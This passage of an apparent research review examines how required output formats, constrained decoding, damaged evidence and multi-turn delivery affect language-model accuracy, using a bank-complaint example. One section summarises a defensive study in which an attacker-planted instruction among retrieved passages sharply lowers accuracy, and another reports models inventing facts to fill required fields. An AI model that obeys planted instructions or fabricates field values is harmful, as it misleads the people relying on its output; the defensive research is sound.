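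Many individual answers can also change when average accuracy changes little. With the request alone, models wrongly answered 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. Since accuracy fell by only about 4 points, roughly 11 questions in 100 must have changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably have occurred between two free-text runs as well. But they were most common where the format made the answer much shorter or much longer, and 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free-text ones. The request may therefore lower accuracy partly by shortening the reasoning.

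Three newer closed models became slightly more accurate on average when asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 2.5 each, mostly on logic puzzles. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. But GPT-5.4-nano did badly when OpenAI's service enforced a format other than JSON. With enforced XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". With enforced JSON, its accuracy in mathematics rose slightly. Lee and colleagues suggest that its training in structured output had focused on JSON.

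### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If the format interferes with the reasoning, a developer can separate them with two-pass formatting. In the first call, the prompt doesn't mention a format, and the model answers in ordinary prose. In the second, the model converts that answer into the required format. For the hotel complaint, the bank would first ask only what it should do, and then ask the model to copy the reason and action from its reply into the schema.

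Adding a second pass recovered most of the loss in the open models. Compared with a single pass, it significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations, with an average gain of 6.8 points, and significantly worsened 2. On mathematics, Qwen3-32B went from about 7 points below its free-text score to 2 points above it. Letting the models think before a single formatted answer produced a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but worsened 11 combinations. Thinking also did not restore writing quality, whereas the second pass partly did.

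Copying an answer can't make it more accurate, so a score above the free-text level needs another explanation. The second call may have completed or corrected some answers, or the scoring software may have missed some answers in the original prose. The second call can also make a correct answer wrong. With one LaTeX prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 36 points below free text on the logic puzzles despite the two passes.

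The method needs two calls and roughly twice as many tokens. The bank could limit the risk in the second call by having the first reply end with the action on a line of its own. Ordinary code could then check that the action in the JSON object matches that line, or build the object without a second call.

### Small models and the three-hour meeting

Ray studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, which have the least spare capacity. The main test gave 1,000 simple problems to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. It compared asking for JSON to enforcing a schema that had room only for an answer. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

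A pipeline can use only the answers that are both right and valid, and their number hardly changed:

| Outcome | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | about 0% |

When the format was requested but not enforced, another 7.7% of outputs contained the right answer in a form the software would have rejected. Enforcing the format recovered few of these answers and mainly replaced failures a parser could detect with ones it would miss.

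The loss of accuracy varied by task and model. In two-step arithmetic, the share of right answers fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, although the share that were both right and correctly formatted rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. The malformed answers may have included some working, which the enforced schema had no room for. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with enforcement because it had handled the JSON request so poorly without it. Qwen2.5-3B, tested separately, dropped in accuracy from 39.0% to 23.7%, so the problem isn't confined to the very smallest models.

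In the calendar case, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. Either the software enforced the schema or the prompt only specified JSON. Ray's checker compared every field except the title with the request, and accepted 91.5% of the entries without enforcement and 48.0% with it. Parsing failures don't explain the difference, because all the outputs were valid in both conditions.

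Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had only a wrong duration, and the other 2 also had a wrong topic. One of the 102 was the 30-minute meeting entered as 180 minutes. The schema allowed this because it required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1. Without enforcement, the model made 17 errors, spread over durations and topics.

Ray shows where the errors fell but not why the mask caused them. The result is puzzling because an exact mask never blocks a model's preferred token if its preferred output is already valid. With the same prompt and no random sampling, the output should be the same with or without the mask, so something besides validity must have differed between the two conditions. It may have been layout. A validator accepts JSON fields in any order and with any spacing, while constrained decoding may allow only one order and spacing, and so push the model away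 from the text it would have written. A difference in the prompts or sampling settings could also explain the result. Until someone repeats the test with these details fixed, the case is better evidence about one complete serving system than about constrained decoding in general.

Ray also lists a two-pass version of the calendar task with 91.5% accuracy, but that version only repackages the answers from the unenforced condition, so its score had to be the same. A separate test of four small models provides some evidence for the two-pass method. Accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that included a reasoning field, and 40.7% with formatting afterwards. The test used only 20 examples per type of task.

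### Spare capacity as an explanation

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a format does harm only when the task already takes most of a model's capacity. Writing valid JSON means keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field names while solving the problem. A model with spare capacity can do both, but one near its limit may skip steps.

Fan's long JSON schema required a description of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Because a long prompt might lower accuracy by itself, Fan also tested a prompt that asked for the same content in prose. On 100 difficult mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a short instruction to think step by step, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with the long schema. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3% with the same three prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about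 89% with all three.

The result for Haiku exaggerates the effect of the format, because a 2,048-token limit cut off 49% of its JSON answers. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, accuracy recovered to 84.0%, about 5 points below free text. Developers can easily avoid truncation once they notice it. The GPT-4o-mini result better supports the capacity argument, because that model never reached the limit and raising it barely helped.

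Fan then varied the schema. The figures come from separate runs, so the free-text scores differ slightly from those above:

| Required output | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 92.3% | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| JSON with only an answer | 91.7% | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON with one field for reasoning | 95.7% | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| JSON with a list of steps | 93.7% | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
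| Long nested schema | 93.0% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

A format with one field for reasoning caused no measurable loss of accuracy in any of the four models. GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy when the format left no room for reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was even lower, at 10%, when a setting forced it to answer through a tool call, because it then wrote only the call's arguments and no reasoning. Asking the model to reason first and format its answer afterwards, within one prompt, recovered 80% of the accuracy Haiku lost with the long schema and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini lost.

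The evidence that strong models are immune is weaker than it looks in the table. When Fan later repeated the long-schema test on Sonnet, the model scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and kept the original figure. But Sonnet's scores under the other conditions stayed stable, so whatever changed harmed only the answers with the long schema. A bank using the model with that schema that week would have gotten less accurate answers because of the format.

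"Capacity" is also hard to measure independently. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate on these problems in free text, so free-text accuracy alone doesn't predict which model will do worse when a format is required. Fan points out that Haiku needed about seven times as many tokens as Sonnet for the same problems. That explains why Haiku ran out of tokens, but a token limit is a simpler explanation for the loss of accuracy than competition between formatting and reasoning.

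### Two results on the other side

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on eight datasets, with prompts that differed as little as possible apart from the format. Every prompt asked for the reasoning as well as the answer, in free text, JSON, XML or YAML (another notation for named fields). They also varied the instruction by assigning the model different roles, then used statistical tests to determine whether the format, the instruction, both or neither had affected accuracy.

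Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested 24 combinations of dataset and format, judged each at two thresholds of statistical significance, and report no effect of the format in 43 of the resulting 48 scenarios. At the usual 5% threshold, the format had an effect in two combinations, and chance alone would produce about one. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML raised accuracy at joining last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%.

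A test can fail to detect a real effect. On questions about running computer systems, JSON raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 25.0% to 33.0%, and even this difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o also scored above 93% on three of the datasets when answering in free text, so these tasks probably did not use its full capacity. The main experiments requested formats without enforcing them. Small models showed effects more often, in 7 of 24 scenarios, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently unaffected.

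A benchmark from particle physics shows a large gain from structure. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) asked models to prepare instructions for programs that simulate particle collisions. Each model wrote the program's own commands in one condition and, in the other, filled in named JSON fields, such as the process and the beam energy, which ordinary code turned into commands. With the JSON fields, successful outputs rose from 21 to 159 out of 210, across five matched requests and 42 model deployments. Average scores improved for 41 of the 42 deployments.

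The scoring favoured JSON, because the software removed surrounding text from JSON answers but rejected commands that had text around them. Singh and Vempati checked the effect of this on 17 of the deployments by allowing surrounding text in both conditions. JSON's advantage remained, though it was smaller than the headline figures imply: models succeeded in 72 of 85 cases with JSON and 11 of 85 with commands.

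The benchmark compares a format that models handle well with one that they often get wrong. Of the 306 failed attempts to write commands, including some outside the matched requests, 302 contained an error of syntax or convention, such as "tbar" where the program expects "t~", and the other four failed purely because of the physics. Neither condition used free text, so the benchmark doesn't contradict the finding that JSON can impair reasoning.

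### Model, task and schema design

GPT-4o's results support opposite conclusions about the effect of a required format because the tasks and schemas differed. Format had little effect on the model in the tests by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, where the schema had two fields and many of the tasks were easy for it. On Fan's harder problems, it lost 14 points with the long schema but none with a single field for reasoning. Haiku 4.5 likewise did well with the simple formats used by Lee and colleagues and badly with Fan's long schema and short token limit.

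Model size predicts the loss in accuracy less well than the studies of small models suggest. Among the open models that Lee and colleagues tested, a format request lowered accuracy by an average of 5.8 points for Qwen3-32B but only 3.4 for SmolLM3-3B, partly because the smaller model was less accurate to begin with. Training probably better explains why some newer models lose less accuracy. Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, but frequently harmed instruction-trained models on tasks that involve generating text. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that training models to work under a grammar improved their constrained outputs by an average of 9.8 points without extra computation per answer. The comparison is with the same models before training, so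 it doesn't show whether their constrained outputs became as good as their free-text ones.

The effect of a required format depends on the task, and some tasks benefit from the order that a schema imposes. In Fan's tests, JSON raised Haiku's accuracy on law questions by 15 points but lowered it on physics questions by 13. It perhaps helped with law because it made the model consider each option in turn. Tam and colleagues found that a format with a short list of permitted answers can also help with classification.

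These findings support using a short schema that puts the reasoning before the answer and leaves calculations to code. For the hotel complaint, the model could return the date of the charge, the date of the earliest contact and a quotation from the call note. Code could then count the days and apply the 30-day rule, though the model would still have to find the phone call.

### Tests on stronger models

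Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in any of these comparisons, on three sets of difficult problems. On 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest, its accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only with JSON, which is not a statistically significant difference. On 198 graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell by 4.0 points with JSON, which is also not significant. Combining the two sets gives a significant result (p = 0.024), but Fan chose that combination after seeing the data. The result is no longer significant when the third set is added, which contains 500 very hard mathematics problems on which JSON made almost no difference.

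With extended thinking turned on, the gap on the contest problems narrowed from 5.3 points to 2.3. This fits the other evidence for reasoning before formatting, but the narrowing could also be due to chance. The data are consistent with either no loss of accuracy for Opus 4.7 or a loss of several points. None of the studies covers the strongest models available in late 2026.

Stronger models still produce outputs that look valid but are wrong. In *JarvisBench*, the benchmark presented in *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote valid-looking calendar files that scheduled people at times when they were unavailable. The benchmark had no free-text condition, so the required format may not have contributed to those errors.

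## Experiments that damage the evidence on purpose

To test whether structured prompting protects a decision from bad evidence, a researcher needs to run both a free prompt and a structured prompt on clean and damaged evidence. Suppose the bank's model gets 90% of clean complaints right with a free prompt and 92% with a structured one. On damaged complaints, the figures are 50% and 70%. The structure adds 2 points on clean complaints and 20 on damaged ones, so its main benefit is protection against damage. If the bank had tested only the structured prompt, it would have seen accuracy fall from 92% to 70% and might have concluded that structure doesn't help.

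### Complaints with compressed, missing or conflicting evidence

Rahman tested a structured pipeline on clean and damaged case files but did not compare it with a free prompt. The 60 cases came from the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and each had a clean version and three damaged ones. The compressed version left out details that later stages might need, the partial-dropout version left out required items without creating a contradiction, and the conflicting version added material that was hard to reconcile. The model GLM-5.2 processed every version at the decision, audit and escalation stages, with 720 calls planned. Seven calls left no usable record because of connection errors.

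An output counted as valid if software could parse it and find the required fields. A stage counted as successful if its output was valid and the model's answer in the `validity_judgment` field was positive. That field contains the model's judgement, not the result of the parser's format check.

| Evidence | Valid at decision | Valid at audit | Valid at escalation | Successful at the same stages |
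|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | 51%, 52%, 42% |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Partly missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Rahman compared each damaged case with its own clean version and found that validity rose by 7 to 37 percentage points across the nine combinations of damage and stage. The three increases for partly missing evidence could be due to chance. A bank that monitored only the share of readable outputs would conclude that compressing its files had improved the pipeline.

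The experiment doesn't show why validity rose. Rahman suggests that a compressed or incomplete file leaves the model with less to put in the required format. That can't be the whole explanation, because validity also rose by 22 to 37 points with the conflicting files, which contained extra material. Another possibility, which nobody has tested, is that a model that detects a problem gives a short, standard answer, which is easier to format correctly.

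### What the success score measures

The counts behind the fall to zero suggest that it is less alarming than it looks. All 85 valid outputs on clean files counted as successful and none of the 385 valid outputs on damaged files did, so the model's judgement separated clean files from damaged ones without exception. A good damage detector would produce the same pattern. If the call note is missing from the hotel file and the model reports that the evidence is inadequate, it has responded correctly, but this score would probably count that response as a failure.

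Rahman acknowledges that the score may reflect the effects of the prompt or the output format as well as inadequate evidence, and that nobody checked the model's judgements. A second indicator, which recorded whether the model rated the evidence as adequate, fell by almost the same amounts, but it adds little independent support because it comes from the same outputs.

The size of the fall is also hard to interpret. Success at the decision stage fell by 51 points, the most it could, because only 51% of the clean outputs were valid. In a pipeline that always produced valid JSON, the same damage could have caused a fall of 100 points.

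About half of the clean outputs were malformed, which left plenty of room for validity to rise. Constrained decoding would have left much less room by preventing most of these format errors. The errors also clustered in particular cases. Of the 60 clean cases, 17 had valid outputs at all three stages, compared with about 7 expected if errors at each stage were independent.

The main experiment used one model and one run, so it can't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated it. The 720 calls cost about $2.27, so cost was not the obstacle to repeating it.

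None of these objections undermines the finding that, in this pipeline, the parser could read more of the outputs when the evidence got worse. Rahman damaged the files deliberately, so it is certain which ones were damaged, and the parser measured validity without relying on the model's judgement. The share of valid outputs is therefore not a reliable way to detect damaged evidence.

### Detecting damage and recovering from it

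The audit stage flagged damage every time it produced valid output for a damaged file: 48 of 48 times for compressed evidence, 41 of 41 for partly missing evidence and 52 of 52 for conflicting evidence. When malformed audits are included, the pipeline received a readable warning in 80% of the compressed cases, 68% of the partly missing cases and 88% of the conflicting cases.

An audit that flagged every file would also detect all of the damage, so the results on clean files matter too. Rahman doesn't report a false-alarm rate, but the model gave a positive judgement in all 30 valid audits of clean files, which suggests that it could tell clean files from damaged ones. The study's public materials leave out the prompts, so an outsider can't check whether obvious clues in the damaged files made this easy.

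Detecting the damage didn't lead to recovery. None of the 112 valid escalation outputs on damaged files counted as recovered. Where compression or dropout had removed a fact from everything the model could see, no prompt could have restored it, as the data-processing inequality implies. The conflicting files are a fairer test, because the right fact may still have been in them. Rahman measured recovery but not whether the model deferred safely. Passing the hotel complaint to an employee with the note "call record missing" would be a good outcome for the bank, even if the model recovered nothing.

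A fairer test of recovery gives the model a way to retrieve the missing facts. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) removes selected facts from an agent's tool responses. In one version, the facts stay unavailable however often the agent searches. In the other, a separate tool returns all of them if the agent makes a valid query. Comparing the versions can distinguish an agent that never looks for the evidence from one that finds it and still acts wrongly. It can also identify an agent that refuses to act when it has permission.

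Agents can change their plans more often without recovering from more faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into tool-using agents' work and compared reasoning models with instruction-trained models from the same families. Across 450 matched pairs, the reasoning models changed their plans 10.4 points more often but detected faults 9.3 points less often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. Agents also missed 41% of quiet faults, which produced no error message to reveal the problem. The perfect detection rate in the complaint study may therefore depend on how visible the damage was.

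### Damaged images and damaged wording

How visible the damage is can strongly affect whether a model detects it. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026), in *What's the Catch?*, gave five open vision-language models short sequences of frames from videos and driving scenes. They either replaced one frame with random noise or swapped two neighbouring frames. Constrained decoding limited the answers to "yes" or "no", so every answer had a valid format. The best result was 99.6% for detecting noise and 57.4% for detecting swapped frames, compared with 50% for guessing. People detected 75% to 92% of the swaps on a smaller sample.

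Hradil and Sánchez Villegas then tried four other wordings of the prompt on Qwen3-VL-8B. None made much difference, including two that told the model to check each pair of neighbouring frames. This is a weak test of step-by-step instructions, because the model still had to answer only "yes" or "no" and had nowhere to write down its checks. Turning on built-in reasoning improved results on some datasets and worsened them on others. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family did better than the smaller ones, which suggests that limited model ability was part of the problem.

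*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, 2026) has the same scoring problem as the complaint study, because it counts uncertain answers as failures. Cheng and Li darkened, blurred or partly covered street photographs and asked models whether it was safe to drive forward. For Qwen2-VL, the share of answers that software could read as a clear decision rose from 4% on clean images to 22% when a black rectangle covered a quarter of the picture. The share counted as wrong fell only from 100% to 98%. So readable wrong answers rose from 4% to about 20%, while most of the other "errors" were answers with no clear decision. "Uncertain" may be the best answer when a quarter of the view is hidden, though a driving system still needs a rule for what to do next. Cheng and Li used the same prompts throughout, so their results can't show whether more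 structure would have helped.

Damaging the wording of a text question can matter as much as changing the prompt. In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 33 undergraduate thermodynamics questions. They first tried 17 prompts on the original questions, ranging from plain requests to several kinds of structured reasoning. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, and the plain requests did about as well as several of the structured prompts. Prompts that told the model to eliminate wrong options did worse. Asking for an analysis before the answer did not significantly improve accuracy.

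In a separate experiment, they damaged the questions and used only a plain prompt:

| Damage to the question | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Less clear wording | 40% | 43% |
| Spelling and punctuation errors | 52% | 41% |
| Imprecise technical terms | 53% | 49% |

Accuracy on the undamaged questions was 52%. Unclear wording did the most harm at the moderate level. Geißler and colleagues say the edits preserved the physical content of each question, but they also attribute the drop in accuracy to unclear wording removing essential constraints. If it does, some questions lost information as well as clarity. The study never tested the 17 prompts on the damaged questions, so it can't show whether any of them would have helped.

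### Irrelevant facts in psychiatric risk scores

Adding irrelevant facts can also damage the evidence. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models to score the risk that a psychiatric patient would need hospital treatment. The 50 invented patients each had 15 relevant features, such as a diagnosis and hours of sleep. The researchers then added up to 50 facts with little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour and whether the patient liked chocolate, in batches of five. They ran every version five times on each model with each of four prompt styles, which produced 44,000 scores.

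The neutral prompt simply asked for a risk score. The "logical" prompt asked for formal reasoning about causes, the "human impact" prompt emphasised personal consequences, and the "clinical judgment" prompt told the model to act as an expert. Panda and colleagues averaged the five scores for each version and defined instability as the absolute change from the same patient's score without the added facts:

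$$\Delta_t = |\bar{r}_t - \bar{r}_0|$$

Here $\bar{r}_0$ is the average score with only the relevant features and $\bar{r}_t$ is the average after *t* batches of irrelevant facts. On average, instability was highest with the logical prompt and lowest with the clinical one. Compared with the neutral prompt, the logical prompt had these effects:

| Model | Overall level of instability | Growth as facts accumulated |
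|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shifted (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.317) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Weak evidence of a shift (p = 0.042) | No clear difference (p = 0.860) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shifted (p < 0.001) | Slower (p < 0.001) |
| GPT-4o mini | Weak evidence of a shift (p = 0.039) | Different (p = 0.001) |

Panda and colleagues say that for Gemini and Llama, the prompt shifted the level of instability without changing its growth. Only Gemini's shift is significant at the study's own threshold of about 0.004, which is corrected for the number of tests. The shifts were presumably upward, in line with the averages, but the paper gives p-values without the size or sign of each effect.

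Claude's instability rose as irrelevant facts accumulated under the neutral prompt (p < 0.001), but not under the logical prompt (p = 0.999). If the second p-value comes from a one-sided test for an increase, as the paper's hypotheses suggest, a value so close to 1 means that instability fell. The logical prompt may have made Claude's scores less stable from the start but less sensitive to each further batch of irrelevant facts. GPT-4o mini's instability also grew at different rates under the two prompts, but the published figures don't show which rate was faster.

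The instability score has a more basic problem, because ordinary run-to-run variation raises it. If scores for one patient are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the average absolute difference between two five-run averages is

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{5\pi}} \approx 0.5\sigma$$

The starting version scores zero for instability because the formula compares it with itself. With a standard deviation of 4 points, later versions would average about 2 points even if the added facts had no effect. This difference could explain part of the jump that Panda and colleagues saw after the first five facts, which was the largest single increase in all four models. A prompt that made scores vary more from run to run would also raise instability without changing its growth, as in Gemini's results.

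The abstract reports a significant increase across all models and prompts, but in the detailed results the rise with accumulating facts is significant at the stricter threshold in only 8 of the 16 combinations. The clinical prompt's apparent advantage over the neutral one isn't significant at that threshold for any model.

When asked how much each variable had contributed, models assigned 0.5 points of risk to having a driver's licence and subtracted 0.2 for liking vegetables. These explanations may not reflect how a model reached its score, but a prompt that asks for a number for every variable gives irrelevant facts a place in the calculation. The logical and clinical prompts both required the contributions to add up exactly, so that requirement can't by itself explain why one had the highest instability and the other the lowest.

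### Step-by-step reasoning with irrelevant text

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of test questions. They sampled 20 answers to each question with the extra text and 20 without it. They then estimated how much the answers would change by chance between runs and subtracted that from the change they observed.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy stayed at 78%. Individual questions still became easier or harder. The chance of a right answer changed by an average of 4.3 percentage points per question, and it fell by an average of 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth. Adding a step-by-step instruction reduced these effects:

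| Questions | Average change without and with steps | Loss on the worst tenth without and with steps |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 and 1.3 points | 19.7 and 6.4 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.1 and 1.7 points | 11.8 and 7.6 points |

This is evidence that a step-by-step instruction can protect decisions when all the relevant evidence is still in the prompt. The instruction worked less well on factual questions, perhaps because writing out steps does more to prevent calculation errors than to recover forgotten facts. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.4, calculation errors made up 62% of the errors that the extra text introduced on MMLU-Pro. Most of these calculation errors disappeared with high reasoning effort, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

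### False passages among true ones

Structured reasoning can also help a model choose between conflicting sources. Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025), in *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, gave 18 models ten passages for each question and replaced the last passage with either a false account or an instruction planted by an attacker. They compared a standard request for an answer with a structured prompt that numbered the passages and gave worked examples of listing the relevant and reliable ones before answering.

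GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of 100 questions was:

| Passages | Standard prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 60% | 63% |
| One false account | 49% | 58% |
| One planted instruction | 3% | 50% |

The false account lowered accuracy by 11 points with the standard prompt and by 5 with the structured one. The planted instruction lowered it by 57 points with the standard prompt and by 13 with the structured one. Across all the models and both question sets, the structured prompt changed accuracy on clean passages by an average of only 1.3 points, so nearly all of its benefit came on corrupted passages.

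Not every model benefited. With a false account, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% under the standard prompt and 60% under the structured one, and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 70% and 63%. With 100 questions, differences this small may be chance, but there is no sign that the structured prompt helped models that already resisted false accounts.

The structured prompt also included an extra worked example in which the model ignored an unreliable passage. Some of the gain may therefore come from that example rather than from listing sources. The scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted as right if it mentioned the correct phrase anywhere. Under the planted instruction, 60% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers contained the correct phrase and 45% contained the attacker's, so at least 5% contained both.

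In the hotel case, a similar prompt might have the model list every document that gives a date for the phone call and pick the most reliable one. This could help if one note has the right date and another has the wrong one.

### Required fields with no evidence to fill them

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what happens when a format demands a fact that isn't in the file. The main test showed 13 models 40 social-media posts with the number of likes and replies but no text from the replies, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in JSON that required a concrete answer in every field. Any specific claim about the reaction counted as invented:

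| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON without a way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that a schema can turn an honest answer into a false one. When the schema had no way to express uncertainty, the model's outputs were valid but consistently wrong, and adding one option eliminated the problem. Usman concludes more broadly that the schema itself causes hallucination, but most of the other models hallucinated without one. Six of the nine open models, along with Claude Sonnet, invented a reaction at least 92% of the time when answering in prose, so a schema could hardly make them worse.

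Enforcing the schema with constrained decoding didn't change this. Five open models invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of outputs, even when the schema allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. None of them abstained in the fields for sentiment, themes or a typical reaction. Two models abstained a total of 12 times in the field for how controversial the post was. Usman interprets this as a willingness to abstain only where doing so has no downside, but 12 answers from two models are weak evidence for that. The result shows that adding an option to a schema doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

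A written instruction was no more dependable. When Usman told six models not to infer sentiment, the instruction had no effect on four of them, including GPT-5.5, if the schema still required a sentiment. Phi-4 went from inventing a reaction every time to leaving every field empty. This test had only ten trials per model.

A second test is closer to the bank's situation. It used 20 customer-support tickets with details such as priority and the number of earlier contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 always chose a sentiment, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority customer who had called three times before. That guess is plausible, so calling it a fabrication may be too harsh, but software that reads the field can't distinguish it from something the customer said. The quotation field accepted any text, and there GPT-5.5 wrote that no quotation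 was available instead of inventing one.

The three Claude models invented nothing on these tickets in any format. When the schema had no option for reporting missing information, Haiku and Sonnet answered in prose, which a parser would reject. Opus returned a JSON object with a different structure, containing the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. All four commercial models filled in every field correctly when the transcript was present, so the refusals were a response to the missing transcript rather than general caution.

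The bank's schema already allows "request_documents" and "escalate". Before relying on them, the bank could remove the call note from a set of solved complaints and count how often its model chooses either option.

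## Experiments on long conversations and chains of steps

Sequential instability can occur when facts arrive gradually and the model's earlier answers stay in its input. In the bank's pipeline, for example, the call note arrives after a draft rejection.

### Tasks revealed piece by piece

Laban and Hayashi measured the effect of this gradual delivery. They delivered 600 instructions in three ways: the original text in one message, the same information as a bullet list in one message, and one bullet per turn, sent by a second model playing the user. In the turn-by-turn version of one arithmetic problem, the first message was "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later turns gave his speed, his target and the melting rate. They ran each version ten times on each of 15 models, at a temperature of 1, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

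Scores with the bullet list were 95% of those with the original text, so the rewording lost little information. Spreading the bullets over several turns lowered scores by 39% relative to the original. All 15 models lost accuracy, including the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell with only two turns.

The simulated users were unrealistic because they never revealed more than one fact at a time. But the scoring of the conversations was lenient, since a model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as it gave a right answer. The newest of the 15 models date from the first half of 2025, and later models may lose less performance.

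Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the loss to unreliability. A model's best-case score on an instruction (the 90th percentile of its ten runs) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points.

Four of the six tasks score an answer as either right or wrong, which makes this split easy to misread. With ten such scores, the 90th percentile is 100 if at least two runs succeed. If the chance of success fell from 90% to 60% on every instruction, the best-case score would stay near 100 while the gap grew from about 30 points to about 96. The results therefore show that models could still solve most of the instructions in some runs, but not that a typical run was nearly as good as before.

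Lowering the temperature helped much less in conversations than in single messages. Reducing it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received the original text at once. When the facts arrived over several turns, the gap stayed at about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. One different word in an early turn can change the later turns.

The models often proposed a full answer before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and relied on that answer in later turns. Translation was an exception. GPT-4o scored no lower when it received a German document two sentences at a time than when it received the whole document, presumably because new sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones. In the hotel complaint, by contrast, the call note arrives late and reverses the decision.

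### Restating and rewriting

Laban and Hayashi tested two ways of restating earlier information, on four of the six tasks. In one, each user message repeated all the earlier facts and added a new one. In the other, the conversation ran as before and a final message then listed every fact. The average scores were:

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original text in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
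| Bullet list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One fact per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One fact per turn, repeating earlier facts | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One fact per turn, full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repetition in every turn recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Laban and Hayashi put the recovery at 15–20%, which matches only the GPT-4o result. The final list recovered 44% for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Laban and Hayashi call the final list unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last in a chat. In a decision pipeline, however, the last step is often known in advance, so the bank's software could list all the evidence just before it asks for the action.

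Even when every fact was restated at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it got the same list in a fresh conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. The prompt still contained the earlier turns, including the model's own premature answers.

Rewriting removes those turns. A separate model call reads the conversation and writes one complete request, and a fresh call answers that request without seeing anything else. Laban and Hayashi recommend that users do this manually by asking the model to consolidate everything so far and pasting the result into a new chat. If the rewritten request were complete, this could work roughly as well as the bullet lists, which scored 84.4 and 90.9. But the researchers had checked their lists by hand. A model might leave out the phone call or state one of its own guesses as fact, and the fresh call would have no way to detect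 the error.

Restating, by contrast, keeps all the evidence because ordinary code can copy the customer's words exactly, but it leaves the old answers in view. The bank could get most of both benefits by having code copy the letters and call notes, but not the model's drafts, into a new prompt. This works less well in a live chat, where a customer might write "no, the other date" or "the second option you gave me". Such messages make no sense without the earlier turns, but a rewriting model could replace them with the date or option the customer meant.

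### Carrying a structured answer forward

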